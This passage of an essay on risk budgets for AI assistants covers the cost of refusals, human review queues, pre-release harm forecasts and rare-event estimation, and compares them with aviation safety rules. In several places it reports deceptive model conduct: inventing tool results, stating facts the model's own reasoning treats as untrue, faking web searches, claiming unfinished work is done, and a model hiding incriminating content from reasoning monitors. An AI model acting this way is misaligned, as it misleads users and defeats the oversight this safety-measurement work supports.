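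*RADE* is a conceptual proposal with no experiment, so it provides no evidence that companies would make better decisions with it. It also takes the probabilities pₖ as given, although they are hardest to estimate for the rare and severe harms that the caps are meant to limit.

### The harm done by declining

In *RADE*, a request that ends without a correct answer adds nothing to usefulness, but the formula doesn't automatically count any harm that results. This is reasonable when someone wanted help with an email, but someone who asks at night whether chest pain needs an ambulance may come to harm if the assistant declines. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that declining has little downside for the company and leaves the user with the unfinished work. A company could correct for this by counting harmful refusals as another type of harm, with their own penalty or cap.

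A cap on harmful answers can increase the total harm if it doesn't count the harm from declining. For example, if 1,000 people ask an urgent medical question, answering them all might harm 20 through bad advice, while declining them all might harm 30 who get no help. If the cap is 1% of answers and the filter can't tell which answers will be bad, the assistant has to decline everyone, because 2% of its answers would be harmful. The company then reports no harmful answers, although ten more people were harmed than if the assistant had answered everyone.

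In such cases the curve of harm against usefulness can mislead, because it treats the two as different things to trade at some chosen rate. When most of the usefulness is harm prevented, both axes measure harm, and the company should choose the point where total harm is lowest.

The curve describes well how a company might act if it were willing to give up a certain amount of usefulness to prevent as much harm as possible. It is less accurate for a company that acts mainly to satisfy regulators, journalists or its own staff, who may disagree about what counts as harm. Such a company might refuse a whole topic because outsiders can easily see the refusal, even if a less visible measure would prevent more harm and leave the assistant more useful.

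### When human reviewers can't keep up

Handing requests to people avoids some of this harm, but a company can do it for only a small share of a large assistant's traffic. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, 1% is 25 million. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need about 260,000 people working eight hours every day.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping reviewers' total time, for example at 100 hours a week for a whole team, so that they can examine each case properly. The cap protects the reviewers, but the queue keeps growing if more work arrives than they can finish.

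A company with limited review time also has to decide which cases to send to reviewers. The answers most likely to be wrong aren't always the best ones to review, since a reviewer may be unable to correct them or the error may do little damage. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends ranking cases by the chance of error, the reviewer's ability to help, the possible impact and the cost of review. When reviewers could check 20% of the outputs in its test, this ranking and a simple ranking by risk gave nearly the same results on users' exposure to wrong answers. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the test's assumptions about which kinds of error reviewers can fix.

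The length of the queue should also affect the threshold. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either gives the AI's answer or sends the query to human experts. The system should send a query when the expected loss from an AI error exceeds the loss from review, including the extra waiting it causes for everyone else. This is Chow's rule with a penalty for declining that rises with the backlog.

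In their model, suppose experts have a 50% chance of finishing a query in each period, and each waiting query adds a penalty of 1 per period. The average total penalty for clearing a queue of one is then 2, and adding an eleventh query to a queue of ten increases the total by 22. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 100 and review has no other penalty, the first query is worth sending to an expert when the chance of an AI error is above 2%, but the eleventh only when it is above 22%. As the queue grows, the system therefore answers queries that it would have sent to an expert when the queue was shorter.

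The system gets feedback on the AI's answer only when an expert checks it. If the system overestimates the AI's accuracy on some kind of query and stops sending those queries for review, it can't correct the error. Saketos and colleagues therefore assume the lowest plausible accuracy until enough reviews have come in, so more queries go to experts at the start.

Their model assumes that the experts are always right. Abbas and colleagues point out that both expert and novice reviewers tend to rely too much on automated suggestions. A company should therefore measure the error rate after review rather than assume it is zero.

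When the queue is full, the system in this model has to give the AI's answer, even if it is doubtful. This might push a company over its cap on harmful answers, but declining the request or making the person wait could also cause harm. A budget that relies on human review therefore has to state how many requests the reviewers can handle and what happens to the rest.

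## Estimating harm rates before release

The certificates and caps described so far need labelled answers from the system that people will use. Before release, a new model has no users, so a company can only forecast how often it will cause harm. Most pre-release tests use deliberately hard prompts, like OpenAI's suicide test, so their error rates can't be used to forecast harm in ordinary traffic.

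### Replaying earlier conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a more direct forecast called deployment simulation. It has four steps:

1. The company draws random user messages from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
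3. An AI grader checks the answer for each behavior on a list. The share of answers that show a behavior is the forecast.
4. After the release, the same grader checks real answers from the new model, and the company compares the two rates.

Testing with real conversations also makes it harder for a model to notice the test and behave better than usual. In the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests.

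The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of behavior, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they made the forecasts in retrospect.

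### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first checked whether the simulation correctly predicted which behaviors would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's tests on hard prompts, which cover nine kinds of forbidden content. Across the three model changes, the real rate of such content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these (92%), and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model scored 0.0% unsafe answers, so the test could not detect any change.

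In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly eight times and the hard prompts nine times, which is little better than chance. Before a release, a company can't know which rates will change a lot, and therefore which forecasts deserve 92% confidence, but it can see how large a change the simulation shows. In the published figures, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases, and the direction was right in ten of those.

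A simpler forecast is that the new model's rates will equal those measured for the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Many rates had barely changed, and for those the simulation's bias caused larger errors than assuming no change. In the 11 categories where rates changed a lot, the simulation was more accurate in eight.

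Only the first set of forecasts could have influenced the release. Williams and colleagues registered it on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, still without having seen the results. Neither set was convincingly better than assuming no change. The March set wasn't convincingly better than the hard-prompt forecasts either, since chance alone would produce such an advantage about 13% of the time. For the April set, this figure was 0.6%, but it rose to 4.7% after they corrected an error that had weakened the hard-prompt forecasts.

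The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
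| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation did best on the first row, where false claims about tools tripled and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. It did worst on the third row, where the real rate was 21 times the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000. Chance doesn't explain this miss. The simulation drew on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, which should have produced about 70 cases at the real rate, but the forecast corresponds to about three.

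To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors did. The researchers suspect that the software that generated the simulated answers differed from the software that serves users, a difference OpenAI has since fixed. Without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

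OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. That is accurate enough for many decisions, but a budget can fail on a single category. If OpenAI had set a limit of 20 per 100,000 for answers that encourage emotional reliance, GPT-5.4 would have passed with a forecast of 10.6 and then exceeded the limit with a real rate of 32.1. The real rate was more than double the forecast in five of the 20 categories. A rule that allowed a release only if every forecast was at most a quarter of its limit would have left enough room for the error in 19 of the 20. One release is too little evidence to fix the margin at four, but a company could update it each time it compares forecasts with real rates.

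The last two rows also give the actual rate of bad answers, which OpenAI left out of its October 2025 post on users in distress. Unsafe help with self-harm appeared in 3.7 of every 100,000 answers. OpenAI had estimated that about 50 of every 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. If all the unsafe answers were replies to such messages, about 7% of those messages would have received one. This is only a rough upper estimate, because the two figures cover different months and use different definitions.

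### What the simulation leaves out

The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and only from the company's "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and the API, through which other companies build on the models. Someone planning a crime has a reason to use a temporary chat or withhold their data, so the real rates for dangerous requests may be higher than the measured ones.

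The forecast and the rate measured after release both depend on the same AI grader, a version of GPT-5. If it missed half of all harmful answers, both rates would be half their true values and the forecast would still look accurate. Comparing them therefore tests the simulation but not the grader, which people have to check separately.

For deceptive behavior, the grader also reads the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. This check is becoming less reliable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior. If the grader relied on written reasoning, part of that drop could be due to misbehavior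 becoming harder to detect.

Agents are also difficult to test because their actions change files and send data, so letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the company wants to forecast. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. When they gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code, a record of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a judge mistook simulated work for real work 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

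The simulation also covers only one answer at a time, so it may miss harm that builds up over a long conversation, though early trials with several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. In a typical category, harm rates changed more from week to week while the same model was in use than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted its hidden instructions. A monthly limit therefore needs to allow for weeks with unusually high rates as well as forecast errors.

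OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which is the simulation's most important limitation for a risk budget. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, the figure reported for mid-2025, a harm at exactly that rate would occur 12,500 times a day. Measuring a harm half as common would take a simulation twice as large.

Kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed are even harder to rule out. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds and found none. They assumed that their search would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times and that there were at most ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out with 95% confidence any new misbehavior more common than about one in 35,000. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, that rate would mean about 71,000 cases daily.

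### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast rarer failures using queries that had not yet caused any harm. An assistant generates its words partly at random, so the same query can produce 999 refusals and then one set of dangerous instructions. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behavior. If two queries both led to refusals in a test, but one has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 and the other of one in a billion, the first is a warning of possible harm after release.

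The highest elicitation probability in a set tends to rise as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain an unusually effective query. Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a regular way. They convert each probability p into a score, s = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

log(share of queries that score at least s) = a·s + b

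Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect such a line at the top end of many distributions. Extending the line to the point where the share is 1/n gives a forecast score for the riskiest of n queries, which is then converted back into a probability.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the single riskiest has 10⁻⁴. As the share falls by a factor of ten, from 1% to 0.1%, the size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to about 2.7 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.8 for the riskiest of 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about one in 60, although the highest in the test was one in 10,000.

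Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract the information. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, including tests with only 100 queries, the share was 72%.

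The average forecast error over all sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must typically have missed by a factor of more than 1,000.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. These are the dangerous errors, because they make a model look safer than it is. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so this one overestimates risk more often than it underestimates it. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. A company that based a budget on the better method would still need a margin to cover the forecasts that are too low.

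Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating answers. But a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key piece of dangerous information. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but the extrapolation was shorter, reaching at most 10,000 queries.

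Forecasting from 90,000 queries to a day's traffic of 2.5 billion extends the line by another factor of almost 28,000, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, but attackers change their approach when one fails. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release, which would help with both problems. The highest elicitation probability seen so far would show how close the model is to a failure, and the company could refit the line as traffic grows.

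### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The extrapolation requires elicitation probabilities, and measuring a small one directly takes many answers. Angell and colleagues showed that testing a single answer per question can miss many questions that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models without trying to get past the safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most probable answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness.

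| Model | Questions answered harmfully in one attempt | At least once in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a question as harmful if any of 10,000 attempts draws a harmful answer, so it isn't a harm rate. By the formula for at least one event, a question with a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer on each attempt has a 63% chance of being counted, although on average 9,999 of 10,000 people who asked it would get a safe answer.

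This kind of repeated test is also very sensitive to mistakes by the AI judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the questions would appear in the last column even for a perfectly safe model. Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% suggests that the judge made such mistakes much less often. If its error rate was the same for every model, these mistakes could account for at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.

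Importance sampling makes these measurements cheaper. Instead of waiting for the real model to produce a rare harmful answer, Angell and colleagues took answers from an altered version that produces them often. They then gave each harmful answer a weight, equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. With k answers, the estimate is

(1/k) × sum of the weights of the harmful answers

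Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 100,000 under the real model and one in ten under the altered one. Its weight is the ratio of the two, or one in 10,000. The answer appears about 50 times among 500 answers from the altered model, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0001 / 500, or one in 100,000, which is the correct value. The real model would need 100,000 attempts on average to produce that answer once.

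The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the real one can. But if the altered model rarely produces one kind of harmful answer, the sample will usually miss that kind and the estimate will usually be too low. So the altered model should resemble the real one as closely as possible while giving many more harmful answers.

In the tests, importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 direct samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer. For some questions, they obtained estimates as low as five in a trillion, which are too small for their direct samples of 10,000 answers to confirm.

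A precise estimate for one wording of a question can be a poor predictor of how often users will get harmful answers. When another model reworded the questions without trying to make them more likely to draw out harmful answers, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Phi-4's probability from about one in a million to 19%. A company would therefore have to estimate the risk for many wordings. Angell and colleagues did this with 7,725 reworded questions and used 30% of them to successfully predict the worst cases among the rest.

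Importance sampling requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or ChatGPT. Other recent methods estimate the probability of rare events in stages. If one prompt in ten passes the first level of severity, and one in ten of those passes the next, then the probability of passing five such levels is one in 100,000, but the tester never has to measure anything rarer than one in ten. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses such stages to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. However, it estimates how often one particular word (or part of a word) becomes the model's most likely next output, which is a much simpler event than a harmful answer.

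In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used as few as 200 answers to estimate how often a model writes at excessive length. Their method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they built their prompts from random numbers and warn that the results don't estimate how common a behavior is in real use. Such estimates can be used to rank models on a common scale, but not to check whether a model meets a risk budget.

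### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's simulation depends on private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could use public conversations instead. They took about 100,000 from WildChat, which volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024, and had five newer OpenAI models each rewrite the last answer. After the new answers were graded, Sheahan and Carroll compared the misalignment rates with those from private traffic.

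Estimates from the public conversations were more accurate than the conversations' age would suggest. In the three releases that Williams and colleagues studied, these estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. An auditor using the public conversations to judge which of two models misbehaved less often in a given way would have been right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not by enough to settle a dispute over a limit. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

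Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though for concealed uncertainty it roughly tripled. For the six behaviors most closely tied to agents and tools, such as false claims about finished work, errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little work with agents and tools.

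The sample size limits how rare a harm an auditor can find. An auditor who reviews 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs in about three of every 100,000 conversations, and a lower chance if the harm is rarer.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the public prompts. GPT-5.4 judged the responses using its own criteria for misalignment. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulated test conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. This suggests that outsiders can compare companies fairly well. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have favored OpenAI's models. Replacing it with the older model o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also from OpenAI.

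All of this evidence depends on real rates that only OpenAI can measure, so outsiders have to take its word for how well the public conversations work. Giving outsiders access inside the company could change that. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, four independent organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review in OpenAI's offices of how well the company's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation. Such reviewers could check the published rates by regrading a random sample of real answers, if their agreement with OpenAI allowed it.

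### How rare a harm each method can reach

The methods produce different kinds of probability, so their lowest figures aren't directly comparable:

| Method | What it estimates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with private conversations | Share of ordinary answers that show a behavior | Down to about 1 in 200,000 |
| Simulation with public conversations | The same, for older and simpler chats | 1 in 100,000 at best, 1 in 33,000 with 95% confidence of seeing a case |
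| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query in a large set | Riskiest of 90,000 queries, from a test of 900 |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Chance of a harmful answer to one question | About 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, lower values unconfirmed |
| Estimation in stages | Chance that a chosen set of prompts produces a simple, measurable output | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion |

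Only the first two rows give a harm rate per answer, which is how a company would normally state its budget, and neither reaches one in a million. To check a limit that strict, the company could multiply the share of messages that make a certain kind of dangerous request by the average chance of a harmful answer to such a request. If one message in 10,000 asks for help with a poison and the model gives harmful help once in 1,000 such requests, the rate is one in ten million. The company can estimate the first factor from ordinary traffic and the second by importance sampling over many wordings of the request.

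The errors multiply too. If each factor could be three times higher than estimated, the true rate could be nine times the estimate, or close to one in a million in this example. The calculation also covers only the requests that the company thought to include, so the company would have to repeat it for every other kind of dangerous request and add up the results.

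## Aviation: dividing one accident rate among many failures

Aviation regulators also have to limit failures that are too rare to measure directly. They start with a tolerable rate of serious accidents and divide it among the failures that could cause one. For airliners, this gives a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition. A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures or errors have on the airplane, such as the loss of all flight displays.

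### Where the number comes from

British regulators developed the calculation for Concorde in the 1960s and for other airliners afterwards, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the European regulator, contains the same steps:

1. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
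2. About 10% of them were due to the airplane's own systems, which gives one per ten million hours.
3. An airplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. An equal share for each is one per billion hours.

The first figure came from experience, the second was a rough estimate, and the third was, in EASA's words, "assumed, arbitrarily". Checking whether a whole airplane meets the target of one in ten million would require analyzing all its systems together, which the British regulators considered impractical. With a fixed allowance, engineers can check each condition separately.

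The drawback is that nobody has to check the total. An airplane with 300 catastrophic failure conditions could meet the limit for each and still have three times the intended accident rate.

The risks from even 100 conditions can add up over a large fleet. Suppose 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in all. A condition exactly at its limit has about a 6% chance of occurring in that time. If all 100 were at their limits, the expected number of catastrophes would be six. The FAA stresses that its figures are not goals or expectations for accident rates. It has kept them because airplanes designed under these figures and other design rules have remained acceptably safe in service.

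### The current rule

The binding rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), contains no such number. In force since September 26, 2024, it requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of that type. The condition also must not result from a single failure, however unlikely that failure is.

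The figure of one in a billion appears in the FAA's guidance, which describes one acceptable way to comply:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
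| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

The word "about" allows some leeway. For the last two rows, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the figure, because data on how often components fail are imprecise. Even a low enough calculated probability isn't sufficient if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

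The choice of severity class can change the limit by a factor of 100. Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic, but the FAA refused, partly to stay consistent with European practice. After manufacturers objected, the FAA also dropped a note defining a "small number" of fatal injuries as one. A risk budget for an assistant would lead to similar disputes, such as whether one suicide belongs in the same class as an attack that kills many people.

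### Fault trees and independence

A manufacturer first lists what each system does, asks what would happen if it failed, and assigns each failure condition a severity class. For the more serious conditions, engineers often draw a fault tree, with the condition at the top and the combinations of failures that could cause it below. They add the probabilities of events when any one of them is enough, which is accurate when the probabilities are small, and multiply them when several independent events must happen together.

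Suppose an airplane loses control of its rudder only if two actuators fail in the same hour, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in that hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in ten billion, well within the limit. But if 1% of actuator failures come from contaminated fluid that disables both, the chance rises to about one in ten million, 100 times the limit.

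The FAA counts multiple failures as one unless they can be shown to be independent. The contaminated fluid would therefore violate the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the contamination is. Engineers have to look for such shared causes, including fires, power losses, faulty sensors that feed several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance.

The 2024 rule also tightens the treatment of latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur, so a backup may already be broken when it is needed. If two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical. For any active failure, the hidden failures that could combine with it to cause a catastrophe may have a total probability of at most one in 1,000. If a backup has a one-in-1,000 chance of having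 already failed, the main system may fail at most once in a million hours.

The same precaution would suit an assistant's filters. If a filter stops working and nobody notices, every dangerous request reaches the model unscreened. A company could send known harmful prompts through each filter every hour to catch outages quickly.

### Why software gets no failure rate

Engineers can use service records to estimate how often a pump breaks, but software doesn't wear out. Its flaws exist from the start and cause errors only when certain inputs arrive. The FAA recognizes that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so it accepts development assurance instead, a planned process of checking that the requirements are complete, that the design meets them and that the developers have found and corrected their errors. This process must be more rigorous when the possible effects of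 a failure are more severe, but it doesn't give a probability that the software will fail.

Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) why testing can't supply the missing number. Suppose a flight computer is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this limit would run for ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 such computers running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

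One shortcut that doesn't help enough is to fix errors as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six experimental programs and found that discovering the last error that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's answer. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs and the errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. If the errors are not independent, the chance of failure could be as high as 1% per hour. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, coincident errors were far more common than independence would predict.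 Showing that such errors are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system.

Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can justify only relatively modest reliability claims. But Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years.

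Their argument therefore doesn't rule out a budget for an assistant's common errors. Their flight computer, which handles ten inputs a second, is allowed to fail on only about three inputs in a quadrillion. A limit of one harmful answer in a million is about 360 million times looser, and a company can test many copies of its model at once. The main difficulty would be grading the answers. But the first section's limit for catastrophes is one in ninety trillion queries, which would be almost as hard to verify by testing as the flight computer's limit.

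### The Boeing 737 MAX

A fault tree can also give a reassuring result because of a wrong assumption about people. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed about twelve minutes after takeoff in Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after takeoff on March 10, 2019. Everyone on board both airplanes died. The report names the automated flight control system as an area of interest in both accidents. That system included MCAS, software that could push the airplane's nose down without a command from the pilots.

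Boeing's safety assessments had assumed "immediate and appropriate pilot corrective actions" if MCAS activated by mistake (Shepardson, 2019), and the FAA had certified the airplane on the basis of such assessments. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both crash investigations, examined these assessments in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It was concerned that the pilots' responses didn't match the assumptions. The board's chairman pointed out that the crews had faced several alarms and alerts at once, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The NTSB also found that the FAA's guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction.

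The danger of a malfunction can depend heavily on the pilots. Suppose a malfunction occurs once in 100,000 flight hours. If every crew corrects it, it may count as major and meet the limit for that category. If one crew in 100 fails to correct it, it causes a crash once in ten million hours, which is as often as the original calculation allowed for all the airplane's systems together. To meet the limit for a catastrophic condition, at most one crew in 10,000 could fail to correct it.

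The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If pilots can recognize a failure and the response doesn't overload them, a manufacturer may assume they will respond correctly. But under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers should verify that crews will recognize the warning, and consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. Boeing made the airplane less dependent on the pilots. Shepardson reported that the revised MCAS uses both of the sensors that measure the airplane's angle to the oncoming air, and can't operate if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

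A company makes a similar assumption if it treats a wrong drug dose as a minor error because users will check with a pharmacist. Unlike an airplane maker, it could measure how often they do, because it has millions of users.

### Dividing an assistant's yearly total

The same division can be tried on an assistant. Suppose it gives a trillion answers a year, or about 2.7 billion a day, and the company allows one million seriously harmful ones. OpenAI's estimates provide the share of messages about suicide and psychosis, and all the other numbers are invented:

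| Kind of harmful answer | Allowed per year | Per million answers of any kind | Relevant requests per year | Limit per relevant request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | 400,000 | 0.40 | 20 billion | 1 in 50,000 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 250,000 | 0.25 | 500 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 100,000 | 0.10 | 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Help with violence | 50,000 | 0.05 | 10 million | 1 in 200 |
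| Reserve for other kinds | 200,000 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1 trillion | – |

Help with violence has the smallest yearly allowance but the loosest limit per relevant request, because so few people ask for it. The reserve is for harms that nobody has listed yet. Without it, each newly discovered kind of harm would push the total over the budget.

The British regulators started from airliners' existing accident rate. A company that picks an appealing total without first measuring its current failure rate may be unable to meet it. OpenAI measured 3.7 cases of unsafe help with self-harm per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, about 150 times the rate in the table. OpenAI's category may include milder failures, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

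An equal split, as in aviation, would be simple but wasteful. If preventing one dangerous medical answer requires 1,000 false refusals and preventing an equally serious one about violence requires only ten, the company should tighten its limit on violence and loosen the one on medical advice. It would keep shifting the allowance until preventing one more harm of any kind requires about the same number of false refusals.

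If traffic doubles and the mix of requests stays the same, fixed limits per request allow two million harmful answers a year. To keep the total at one million, the company would have to halve every limit. The limit for self-harm would become one in 4,000, and a 90% certificate would require about 9,200 clean labelled cases instead of about 4,600. Aviation's limits are per flight hour, so the number of accidents they allow also grows with traffic. This is reasonable when each additional flight or answer also benefits someone, but it is a poor rule for a catastrophe that would affect everyone, including people who never use the service.

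Shared causes don't change the expected total, but they make very bad periods more likely, as the first section showed. One million harmful answers a year is about 2,700 on an ordinary day. If a flawed update multiplied every rate by 100 for three days, about as long as OpenAI's sycophantic model was fully in use, it would produce about 820,000 harmful answers, most of the year's budget, before the company could withdraw it.

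Shared causes raise the average failure rate when safeguards are meant to back each other up. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 100 and the model answers one in 100. If those failures were independent, only one dangerous request in 10,000 would get past both. If the same disguise works against both, the figure could be as high as one in 100.

### How far the comparison goes

Engineers can calculate an airplane's failure rate from the known failure rates of its pumps, sensors and wires. A language model has no separate part for medical advice, because the same network writes every answer. The table therefore divides harms by the kind of request, and the company has to measure each rate directly. Only the stages around the model, such as filters and human review, could be branches of a fault tree, and their failures are rarely independent.

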